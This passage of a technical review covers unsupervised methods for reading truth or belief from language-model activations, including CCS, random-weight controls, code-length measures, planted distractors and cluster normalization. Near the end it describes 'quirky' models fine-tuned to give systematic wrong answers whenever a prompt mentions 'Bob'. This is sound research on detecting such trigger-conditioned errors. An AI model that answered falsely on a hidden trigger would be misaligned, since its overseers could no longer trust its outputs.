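Researchers should also re-match questions only with others that use the same prompt wording. Otherwise, mismatched pairs would differ in style as well as content, and either difference could raise the loss.

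### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the text, the pairs and the probe but replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If the probe does as well as before, its success doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared supervised truth probes with trained and random network weights. They trained four kinds of probe on layer 12 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using 70% of a set of statements about animals, and tested them on the other 30%. With the trained network, all four reached an AUROC of 1.0. With random weights, three scored between 0.50 and 0.52, and the fourth, which uses the line between the average true and the average false activation, scored 0.58.

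Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes "cannot independently construct a truth direction". The experiment shows that the probes need something the network learned, but this could be simpler than truth. Li and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 suggest that random weights can also make words harder to identify. A probe might fail on the untrained network because it can't recognize the animals, and succeed on the trained one partly by learning facts about them from the labels.

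The objection that a probe can learn facts from its labels has less force for CCS, which trains on consistency instead. But methods without labels can also produce good scores on untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. A language model then describes each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

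Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with several randomized versions:

- One used the model's original weights from before training.
- One replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- One did the same but kept the trained word vectors.
- One kept the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

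In many settings, the first three versions scored about as well as the trained model. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. Only the last version, in which a word no longer had a consistent vector, scored close to chance. The overall score didn't capture a difference in the features. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomized models were mostly active on one or a few.

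For CCS, the version that keeps the trained word vectors would be the most demanding control, because the network can still pass on what those vectors contain. If CCS did much better on the fully trained network, that network's later layers must have added something the probe used. Researchers would need to report held-out loss as well as accuracy. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Heap and colleagues tested CCS this way, and no other study appears to have either.

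Another check takes less work and uses the trained network's activations before the first layer. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activations there. Before the first layer, the two members of a pair have identical activations at the full stop, so the AUROC must be 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the average AUROC before the first layer was 0.534 across six models, so some of the apparent truth signal came from the word itself. With CCS, this check is automatic when researchers read the activations at "Yes" or "No", because all "Yes" inputs normally have the same activation before the first layer and centring reduces it to zero.

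### A counterpart to selectivity

For CCS, the nearest equivalent of selectivity is to train one probe on true pairs and another on mismatched pairs, test each on held-out pairs of its own kind, and subtract:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{mismatched}} - L_{\text{true}}$$

A large positive $\Delta$ would mean that the logical link between the two inputs helps the probe stay coherent on new questions. Calculating $\Delta$ requires no labels, not even for the sign. The measure follows from the definitions, but no study appears to have used it.

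Its main weakness is that $\Delta$ depends on how confident the second probe is. Mismatched pairs contain no rule that applies to new questions. A probe that has overfitted them and outputs 0 or 1 at random has a held-out loss of about 0.75, while one that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2. If the probe for true pairs has a loss of 0.1, $\Delta$ is 0.65 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, even though the loss on true pairs is the same. Researchers should therefore report both losses and $\Delta$.

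The best achievable value also depends on the data. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes this point about probe scores in general and proposes comparing each score with a floor, which simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows. In one experiment, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still covered about 80% of the distance between floor and ceiling. For CCS, the best achievable value is similarly limited when the model is unsure about many questions. In the table above, a probe with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 is as coherent as a fully certain one, but mismatching raises its loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.75 for the certain probe.

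Using only the consistency term solves this particular problem. Researchers could take one trained probe and compare its incoherence on true and mismatched held-out pairs:

$$\frac{\sum_i (p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2}{\sum_i (p_i^+ + p_{\pi(i)}^- - 1)^2}$$

The ratio is 0 for both truth probes in the table. A value near 1 means the probe is no more coherent about one question than about two unrelated ones, and a value near 2 means its output doesn't depend on the answer. Averaging the denominator over many re-matchings would make the ratio more stable. If all outputs are close to 0.5, both sums are close to zero and the ratio is meaningless.

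Neither $\Delta$ nor this ratio measures how much a probe can memorize, which was the original purpose of a control task. New questions are re-matched at random, so memorizing the matches used in training can't help a probe on them. Random labels for individual statements have the same flaw. To measure memorization, the same mismatches must appear in both training and testing. With several wordings of each question, researchers could re-match the questions once, keep the same partners in every wording, and then train on some wordings and test on the others.

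Suppose the questions about Paris and Oslo exchange their "No" inputs in every wording. A probe can then satisfy the loss by outputting 1 for everything about Paris and 0 for everything about Oslo. If its outputs remain coherent on new wordings, it has learned to identify the questions and stored an arbitrary value for each. This may be easier than memorizing answers to true pairs, which also requires distinguishing "Yes" from "No" for each question, so the control could overestimate the danger of memorization. The control would still show whether a multilayer probe stores arbitrary values more easily than a linear one, which a comparison on new questions can't show.

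## Can information and code length be measured without labels

Mutual information and code length both describe how well the activations predict a target, such as a truth label. CCS has no such target, so applying either measure requires choosing one. The target could be the probe's own answers, reference labels added after training, or the other member of each contrast pair.

### The probe's own answers

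Suppose a probe classifies half of all statements as true and the other half as false, and call its answer $A$. The activations $R$ completely determine this answer, so

$$I(A;R) = H(A) - H(A \mid R) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Mutual information is the same for a perfect truth probe, a probe that detects whether a city's name begins with a vowel (if half of them do), and a random direction cut at its midpoint, so it can't rank them. It depends only on the share of statements that the probe classifies as true. If that share is 90%, the mutual information is 0.47 bits.

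Using the probe's probabilities doesn't help either, because the measure then favors confident outputs, as the CCS loss does. Suppose each answer is drawn at random, with the probe's output as the probability of "true". If the output is 0.7 for half of the statements and 0.3 for the rest, the answers share 0.12 bits with the activations. Multiplying the probe's weights by five leaves its direction unchanged but moves the outputs to about 0.99 and 0.01, which raises the information to 0.89 bits.

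Code length can rank directions. Alice now sends Bob the probe's answers, and Bob trains a fresh probe on those he has already received. Voita and Titov point out that mutual information limits how far any code can compress the labels on average. Here the limit is a saving of one bit per statement for every balanced probe, so code lengths differ only because some splits are easier for Bob to learn than others.

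The perceptron, a simple learning rule, shows what makes a split easy. Bob starts with all his weights $w$ at zero and predicts each answer from the sign of $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation. When he is wrong, Alice corrects him, and he adds $h$ to $w$ if the correct answer was "true" or subtracts it if the correct answer was "false". Suppose that a direction $w^*$ of length one separates the two groups, that every activation is at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, and that no activation is longer than $\ell$.

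- Each correction raises $w \cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $m$ corrections the weights have a length of at least $m\gamma$.
- Each correction raises the squared length of the weights by at most $\ell^2$, because Bob's old weights pointed the wrong way for that statement. After $m$ corrections, the length is at most $\ell\sqrt{m}$.

Together these give $m\gamma \le \ell\sqrt{m}$, and therefore

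$$m \le \left(\frac{\ell}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

Alice only has to tell Bob how many mistakes he will make and where. For $n$ statements, this takes

$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{m} \text{ bits}$$

Suppose 1,000 political statements have activations of length at most 10. The left-wing and right-wing statements lie at least 5 units from the boundary between them, and the true and false ones lie at least 1 unit from theirs. Bob makes at most 4 mistakes on political leaning, so Alice needs at most 45 bits. On truth he could make 100 mistakes, which would take 474 bits. The code for truth may turn out shorter, but only the wide political gap guarantees a short code. Widening that gap would improve the guarantee for political leaning and change nothing for truth.

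The measure is still useful because, by the counting argument for codes, a probe whose answers have a short code follows a broad feature of the activations rather than an arbitrary split fitted to its training pairs. That feature could be truth or anything else prominent.

Experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, in which truth and political leaning were uncorrelated. Even with a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct, almost every method, including CCS, gave answers that matched political leaning better than truth. In another test, the researchers added irrelevant features to solutions of mathematics problems. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods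 lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

The researchers suggest that agreement with a character is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense. But they infer prominence from the same drop in accuracy that prominence is supposed to explain. Code length could measure prominence independently, since experimenters know which solutions carry a planted feature and can check how many bits a fresh probe needs to learn it.

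Matching the pairs carefully doesn't remove the problem. When Vicidomini combined affirmative pairs with negated ones, the top direction of the differences closely tracked whether the claim would be true without the "not" (a cosine similarity of 0.959) rather than whether the whole statement was true (0.157).

A method that works on labels instead of directions uses a score much like a code length. *Internal Coherence Maximization*, introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. Its score is the sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others. Alice couldn't use it as a code, because Bob would need labels he hasn't received yet. Giving every example the same label would score very well. If the model predicted each of 1,000 identical labels with a probability of 0.99, they would take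 14 bits, compared with 152 bits for truthful labels predicted with a probability of 0.9. The method therefore adds a logical rule, for example that two different answers to a problem can't both be correct.

This works well when the model already has the right concept. When the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote, the method reached 80% accuracy, as high as with correct labels, while human annotators managed about 60%. It did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way of knowing that preference. Predictable labels are a good guide to truth if the question makes truth the most salient concept, but LIAR shows that asking about truth doesn't guarantee this.

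A consistent set of errors can also be easy to predict. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) applies this reasoning to training the language model itself. A model has to memorize random errors one by one, but a coherent false theory may be as short to describe as the true one, in which case compression doesn't favor the truth. The evidence for this account is mixed. It implies that models should resist a wrong rule more strongly if the rule contains more constants, but the experiments found no such trend.

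### Reference labels added afterwards

Researchers can also train CCS without labels and then measure how many bits its scores save when sending reference labels. Suppose Alice wants to send the labels for 1,000 statements to Bob, who has the probe's score for each. She tells him where to put the cutoff (10 bits), which side is "true" (1 bit), how many statements are exceptions (10 bits) and which ones they are. The total is 21 bits if there are no exceptions and 485 bits if there are 100.

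This is ordinary supervised probing with a single number in place of the full activations, and it measures agreement with people's answers. Suppose one probe reads the model's beliefs perfectly, and the model disagrees with the labellers about 100 statements. Another probe reads what most people would say, which the model also represents. The first probe has a code length of 485 bits and the second has 21, so choosing the shorter code selects the wrong probe.

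Labels are more useful for choosing between a few candidates that researchers have found without them. Four directions with two possible signs each make eight candidates, and naming one takes 3 bits. How many labels this requires depends on how often the candidates are wrong. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of statements agrees with $n$ randomly chosen labels with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With $N$ candidates, the probability that any such candidate passes is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

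$$n = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the general rule that a target with a $k$-bit description takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ examples. The table uses an error rate of 10% and a 5% risk of accepting a worse candidate.

| Choice | Bits | Labels |
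|---|---|---|
| 4 directions, with sign | 3 | 51 |
| 20 directions, with sign | 5.3 | 67 |
| Any combination of 20 directions, with sign | 21 | 176 |

Even Roger's 20 bits, plus one for the sign, would therefore take fewer than 200 labels. A linear probe trained directly on 4,096 activation entries has no comparable guarantee with that many labels, because it can fit any labelling of 200 statements.

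The calculation assumes that at least one candidate agrees with every label. Schouten and Bloem report a case where neither of the two strongest directions does, using COPA, the dataset about causes and effects. The strongest direction separated answers by sentiment. For a host who served dinner, for example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". It predicted the right answer 53% of the time, and the second-strongest direction 70%. Choosing between them takes one bit, but if their errors are independent and both signs are known, it takes about 43 labels to give the better direction a 95% chance of scoring higher.

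Labels also can't distinguish between candidate directions that classify every labelled statement the same way. If two directions differ only on questions that nobody can answer, no number of labels for easy questions will distinguish them.

*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, a post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues on the experiments with LIAR, proposes finding candidates on hard questions without labels, then using labels from easy questions to select the truthful one. In their tests, the candidates were 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, and the labels came from statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". They averaged all the candidates rather than selecting one, giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one at chance, so it would have 30%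 of the total weight if the other 127 candidates were at chance.

Only averages of principal components followed truth more closely than political leaning on LIAR, but they failed a similar test on news comments, where they followed toxicity when the prompt was about sexual content. Some of the averages used no labels and weighted candidates by their agreement with the rest, so the success on LIAR may not have come from labels.

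Easy labels did better in another test, which involved detecting malicious sequences of computer commands. A supervised probe trained only on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### One member of a pair as the target

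The contrast pairs provide a target that requires no labels. Bob knows the "Yes" score $s^+$ for each question, and Alice sends him the "No" score $s^-$. If the probe is coherent, Bob can largely predict $s^-$ from $s^+$, so Alice needs fewer bits to send it.

Assume that the two centred scores follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with correlation $r$. Sending a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a precision of $\delta$ takes about

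$$\log_2 \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}}{\delta} \text{ bits}$$

Once Bob knows $s^+$, the standard deviation of $s^-$ falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The precision cancels when we subtract the two code lengths, so the saving per pair is

$$\log_2 \frac{\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$$

This is also the mutual information between the two scores. It is closely related to Schouten and Bloem's ratio, which compares the variation of $s^+ + s^-$ with the variation of the separate scores. If both scores have the same variance, the ratio equals $1 + r$.

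| Correlation $r$ | Ratio | Saving per pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 0.01 | 2.83 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.20 |

The formula contains only $r^2$, so correlations of −0.9 and 0.9 save the same number of bits. A coherent probe gives the members of a pair opposite scores, so its correlation is negative. But a probe that detects only the city in a question gives both members the same score, so its correlation is 1 and Bob can predict $s^-$ perfectly, even though the score doesn't depend on the answer. Researchers can therefore count the saving as coherence only when $r$ is negative.

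With this check, the saving has two advantages over the CCS loss. Multiplying the weights by five leaves $r$ unchanged, so larger weights bring no benefit. The saving also doesn't penalize uncertainty. If a probe has no bias and its two outputs always sum to one, the correlation is −1 whether the outputs are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01.

A linear probe can reach a correlation of −1 on its training pairs by overfitting, so the saving has to be measured on held-out pairs. If the scores there are unrelated, $r^2$ still averages about $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ pairs by chance, but this gives an apparent saving of only about 0.7 bits for the whole dataset. By comparison, a correlation of −0.5 across 400 held-out pairs saves 83 bits.

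The Gaussian assumption makes the formula overestimate the saving for the best probes. Suppose every score is near 1 or −1, depending on truth, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The correlation is −0.99 and the formula gives 2.8 bits. The real saving can't exceed 1 bit, because the two scores share only the answer to a yes-or-no question. The formula assumes Alice sends $s^-$ using a code for one broad bell curve, when a code for the two narrow groups would be shorter. For scores like these, the correlation is easier to interpret than the number of bits.

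The saving can also be zero for an accurate probe, because it measures coherence rather than accuracy. Suppose truth adds 1 to one score and subtracts 1 from the other, the topic of the question adds the same random amount to both, and each score has its own noise. The topic effect and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The negative correlation from truth then cancels the positive correlation from the topic, so $r = 0$ and the formula gives no saving. But the topic doesn't affect which score is higher, so the probe still picks the right answer 92% of the time.

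Nor does it identify truth, since the probe that combines the city's first letter with "Yes" or "No" would have a correlation of −1.

### Truth in the activations without a belief

The data-processing inequality explains why supervised measurements don't settle what a model believes. Let $T$ be the truth of a statement, $S$ its text and $Q$ the model's credence in it. If the credence is a function of the activations, and the activations preserve the text, then

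$$I(T;Q) \le I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

Suppose a model has learned nothing about the towns of some country and gives a credence of 0.5 to every statement about where they are. Its credences then carry no information about which statements are true, but its activations still carry the full bit. With enough labels, a strong probe could therefore classify the statements correctly even though the model's credence in each is 0.5. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that a perfect grammar probe provides insights about language and not about the activations, and by the same reasoning a perfect truth probe for these statements would provide insights about geography.

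Credences can carry a lot of information about truth without being accurate. If a model gave every true statement a credence of 0.1 and every false one 0.9, its credences would carry the full bit of information about truth but would favor the wrong answer every time.

Suppose researchers somehow knew Llama's real credences and used them as the target. Those credences depend only on the text Llama reads. GPT-2's activations and those of an untrained network both preserve the text, so they contain all the information about Llama's credences. Mutual information therefore couldn't show where a credence is, or even which model holds it. Code length could help, because Llama's credences should be much easier to learn from Llama's activations than from an untrained network's. But measuring it would require the credences as labels.

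Vicidomini's experiments show how hard it is to distinguish what a model encodes from what a probe learns in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 64 of 200 prompts (32%) from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts, but a supervised linear probe separated true from false CounterFact statements with an AUROC of 0.854. The model may encode some facts that it can't produce, and the test counted only the first eight tokens of one completion, so 32% is a lower bound on the share of these facts that the model encodes. The probe may also have learned from its labels which kinds of completion tend to be right.

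The top direction of the differences reached 0.792 on the same statements. It used labels only to choose its sign and layer, so it can't have learned facts from them, and its score, though lower, is better evidence about the model. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the gap between it and the supervised probe widened from 0.06 to 0.20. Vicidomini attributes this to truth lying along different directions for different kinds of material, which a single direction can't cover. A supervised probe that worked out part of the answer itself would also produce a gap.

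## Can these controls tell a credence from another feature

A probe can pass every control for memorization and still not measure the model's beliefs. The controls can show that its outputs track a regularity in the activations, and that its coherence depends on both inputs being about the same question. A probe that tracks a feature unrelated to truth can meet both conditions. Researchers can test whether a probe tracks such a feature instead of belief by adding one to the inputs and checking whether the probe's outputs change with it.

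### Moving the control task into the inputs

Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags. CCS trains probes without labels, so experimenters randomize the text instead. They add one of two phrases to each question at random, train the probe as usual, and score its answers twice, once against the reference labels and once against the phrase added.

The two scores limit each other. On about half of the questions, the planted feature points to the correct answer, so the probe matches both or neither. On the other half, it matches exactly one. If $a$ is the probe's accuracy on the first half,

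$$\text{accuracy on truth} + \text{accuracy on planted feature} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A probe's accuracy on truth and its rate of agreement with the planted feature therefore can't add up to more than 150%. A probe that always matches the planted feature scores 50% on truth, and one that scores 80% on truth can match the planted feature at most 70% of the time.

A probe that scores high on a control task has enough capacity to store arbitrary answers. Even a probe with very little capacity can score high on a planted feature, which means that it learned an arbitrary feature instead of truth.

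It can also happen without training, so random probes are again a useful baseline. In the earlier idealized calculation, truth had strength $r$ relative to everything else in the differences between pair members. If a planted feature adds a second contrast of strength $u$, random probes with the better sign have an average accuracy on truth of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}$$

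With $r = 1$, this figure falls from 75% without a planted feature to 60% with one of strength 3. The same probes would match the planted feature 86% of the time. If a trained probe does the same, the cause may be the activations rather than the training.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 2023. They mainly used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and also tested two versions of T5, which has 11 billion. They trained 50 CCS probes in each experiment, differing only in their starting weights. They compared CCS with the first principal component of the differences and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They used random probes as a floor and a supervised probe as a ceiling.

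In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended in "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Every unsupervised method predicted the sentiment of the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. The principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy.

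Both members of a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that output 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" would give both members the same output and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that the model can also represent a combination of the random word and the answer. Suppose one entry of the activations is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Half of the "positive" inputs end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the entry averages zero and centring leaves it unchanged. The entry also has opposite values for the two members of every pair, so a probe that reads it can have a low CCS loss.

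Such a probe has the same form as the vowel probe from Farquhar and colleagues' theorem, so it passes the same controls, including the test with mismatched pairs. The result also weakens the hope that truth is one of only a few features that a network combines with the answer. Combining "Banana" with "positive" has no obvious use for predicting text, yet the combination was prominent enough for the first principal component to capture it.

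The effect varied by task and model. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the correct answer remained Chinchilla's most prominent contrast, and the principal component and k-means still found it. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant than the other version, whose unsupervised probes were near chance on the topic task even though a supervised probe succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the answer was present but perhaps not prominent enough. The supervised probe's success is weak evidence for this, because they report its accuracy on its training data, where a linear probe with enough weights can fit any labels.

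### A character's opinion

Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so the second experiment planted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. After each review, the researchers added a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. One statement of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while the instruction-trained T5 needed several.

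Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have detected an opinion at all. A probe that only detects whether Alice's word matches the last word of the prompt (both "positive" or both "negative") would give exactly the same answers as one that detects Alice's opinion. The experiment shows that CCS can follow something other than the review, but not that it found a simulated belief.

The third experiment avoided this by never stating Alice's opinion on the final question. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. In the modified version, she was an anti-capitalist who gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Half of the test questions were about companies. The researchers chose each probe's sign using only the other half, so they could see whether its answers reversed on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but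 were accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods were accurate on both.

Even this is hard to interpret because of the wording, since each prompt ended with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". If Alice avoids the right answer about companies, a prompt in which she gives the wrong one describes her accurately. A probe whose output matched Alice's answers could therefore have been detecting whether the prompt's statement about her was true.

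Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate about companies and none reversed their answers, even though the model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 96% to 39%. This is good evidence that a CCS probe's answers can differ from the model's output. The researchers suspect that Alice's view was less prominent in a model a tenth the size of Chinchilla.

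It is also unclear how often these failures would affect CCS as Burns and colleagues used it. They kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of their runs. But the theorems give no reason to expect the run with the lowest loss to be the one unaffected by Alice's opinion.

### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the prompt without planting a feature, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths, whether or not the prompt attributed these instructions to a "Professor Smith". They argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge.

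Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too ambiguous, and the results on it too variable, to support a conclusion. They repeated the test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Plain question | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| First principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
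| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

A supervised probe could read truth equally well with all three prompts, so the instructions probably changed how prominent truth was in the activations, rather than whether it was there. Researchers without labels would not know which prompt to choose.

Farquhar and colleagues' other argument is that CCS agrees with the first principal component more often than expected by chance. They calculated chance agreement by assuming independent errors, so that two methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ should agree on a share $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the questions. This baseline is unrealistic because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both methods get the easy half of the questions right and guess independently on the rest. Each has an accuracy of 75%, and they agree on 75% of the questions, although the formula gives 62.5%. Agreement above that baseline is therefore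 weak evidence that two methods use the same feature.

### Competing features in Llama 3.1

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* repeated these tests in 2026 with more natural distractions. It used Llama 3.1 8B, with random probes as a baseline. The mathematics test used school problems from GSM8K. Each prompt gave a problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was better. The planted opinion was a remark that a professor had arrived at one of the two answers.

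Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy in this test, far more than with unusual punctuation or a change of tense. The test also improves on the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, because the professor gave a number and the prompt ended in "True" or "False", so a probe couldn't succeed by matching two copies of the same word. It could still have detected whether the professor's number appeared in the first solution, so the result doesn't establish that the probe read a belief either.

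The researchers planted nothing in LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political statements. They gave the model these statements with one of two claims, either that the statement was left-wing or that it was factually correct. Every method correctly followed political leaning when the claim was about politics, but nearly all of them also followed it when the claim was about facts. A model of this size may lack the information to judge many of the statements, so even a perfect reading of its credences might agree poorly with the fact-checkers. That would explain low accuracy on facts, but not why the answers followed political leaning.

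The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. Each prompt included either the claim that a comment was toxic or the claim that it was sexually explicit. When the claim was about sexual content, the answers from nearly every method matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual content, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which doesn't use a probe. In this method, the model labels some examples, then labels them again with its first labels in the prompt.

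The test that mixed mathematics with political value judgements used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Its measure of confidence is easy to misread. If $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics, $P$ for the scores on political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages, the share of the variation that comes from mathematics is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

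Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Scores on mathematics | Scores on political claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half −1 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 1 | All −1 | 0% |

A low share can therefore mean that a method is overconfident about politics, or that it separates the two subjects regardless of truth. CCS did the latter, much as other probes had found "Banana" and "Shed", but here the contrast came from combining two datasets. The researchers acknowledge that such a mixture is unrealistic.

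Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. They count this as overconfidence because the claims have no factual answer. But a model could have a settled political view, and a high score would then describe that view correctly.

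### A distraction that nobody planted

The same problem occurs in COPA, an ordinary benchmark about causes and effects. Each prompt describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. One prompt in each pair ends in "1" and the other in "2". For example, after "The scientist conducted an experiment", the sentiment direction that Schouten and Bloem found scored "She fabricated her data" at 3.91 and "She validated her theory" at −2.94.

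The examples with scores near zero also suggest that the direction doesn't track plausibility. After "I pushed the gas pedal", the options were "The car accelerated" and "The car door opened". The first is obviously right, but neither is especially good or bad, and their scores were only 0.04 and 0.33. If the direction tracked plausibility, it should have separated them easily.

The second-strongest contrast was 70% accurate, higher than any of 30 CCS runs (the best reached 68%, and the median was 55%). The model therefore represented something close to the right answer, and CCS usually missed it. Schouten and Bloem examined this direction because its eigenvalue stood out from the rest, so the 70% doesn't come from searching many directions for a good score. But they still needed labels to find out that it was more accurate than the first direction.

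### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose removing the distracting feature before training the probe. They average the two activations of each contrast pair, which cancels whatever differs between them, and cluster the averages. They then centre and rescale the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster.

If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", this removes the combined feature. Within the "Banana" cluster, the entry described earlier is 1 for every "positive" input, so centring reduces it to zero. An entry that tracks truth is unaffected if half of the reviews in the cluster are positive. The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B in percent.

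| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary centring | Centring within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random words | First principal component | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 68 | 69 |

These are large gains for CCS, though supervised probes reached 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. A probe with 77% accuracy could still match the planted feature 73% of the time, so that score doesn't rule out the distraction. With Alice's opinion, clustering lowered accuracy on one of the six models tested, Phi-2.

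The method did not carry over to the professor test, where *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found no appreciable improvement with either CCS or the first principal component. One possible reason is that the clusters did not separate the mathematics problems by the professor's opinion, because the problems differ in many other ways.

A deeper problem is that the correct answer, like the distraction, is a property of the whole pair. Averaging doesn't cancel whether a review is positive, just as it doesn't cancel "Banana". If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" input in the first cluster would be true, and centring would remove truth instead of the distraction. The method therefore works only if the distraction determines the clusters and the answer doesn't. Laurito and colleagues note that it relies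 on the averages containing no information about knowledge, and say this may need further investigation.

### Paraphrases and further laws

A belief should stay the same when someone rewords the statement. A team at EleutherAI, a research group, built this idea into a method called VINC, which Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, offer as an alternative to CCS that takes less time to train. It looks for the direction that maximizes

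$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar s^+) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar s^-)\right] - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar s^+, \bar s^-) - \beta V$$

Here $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ are the scores of a statement and its negation, averaged over several paraphrases, and $V$ is the variation in score between paraphrases of the same statement. The first term rewards prominent contrasts, the second rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and the third penalizes scores that depend on wording. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms.

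EleutherAI used models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* to test a version that can also use labels. These models were fine-tuned to make systematic errors when a prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer correctly when it mentions "Alice". The team trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the direction between the average true and the average false activation and 0.611 for the first principal component of the differences. The best settings gave no weight to consistency between a statement and its negation. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

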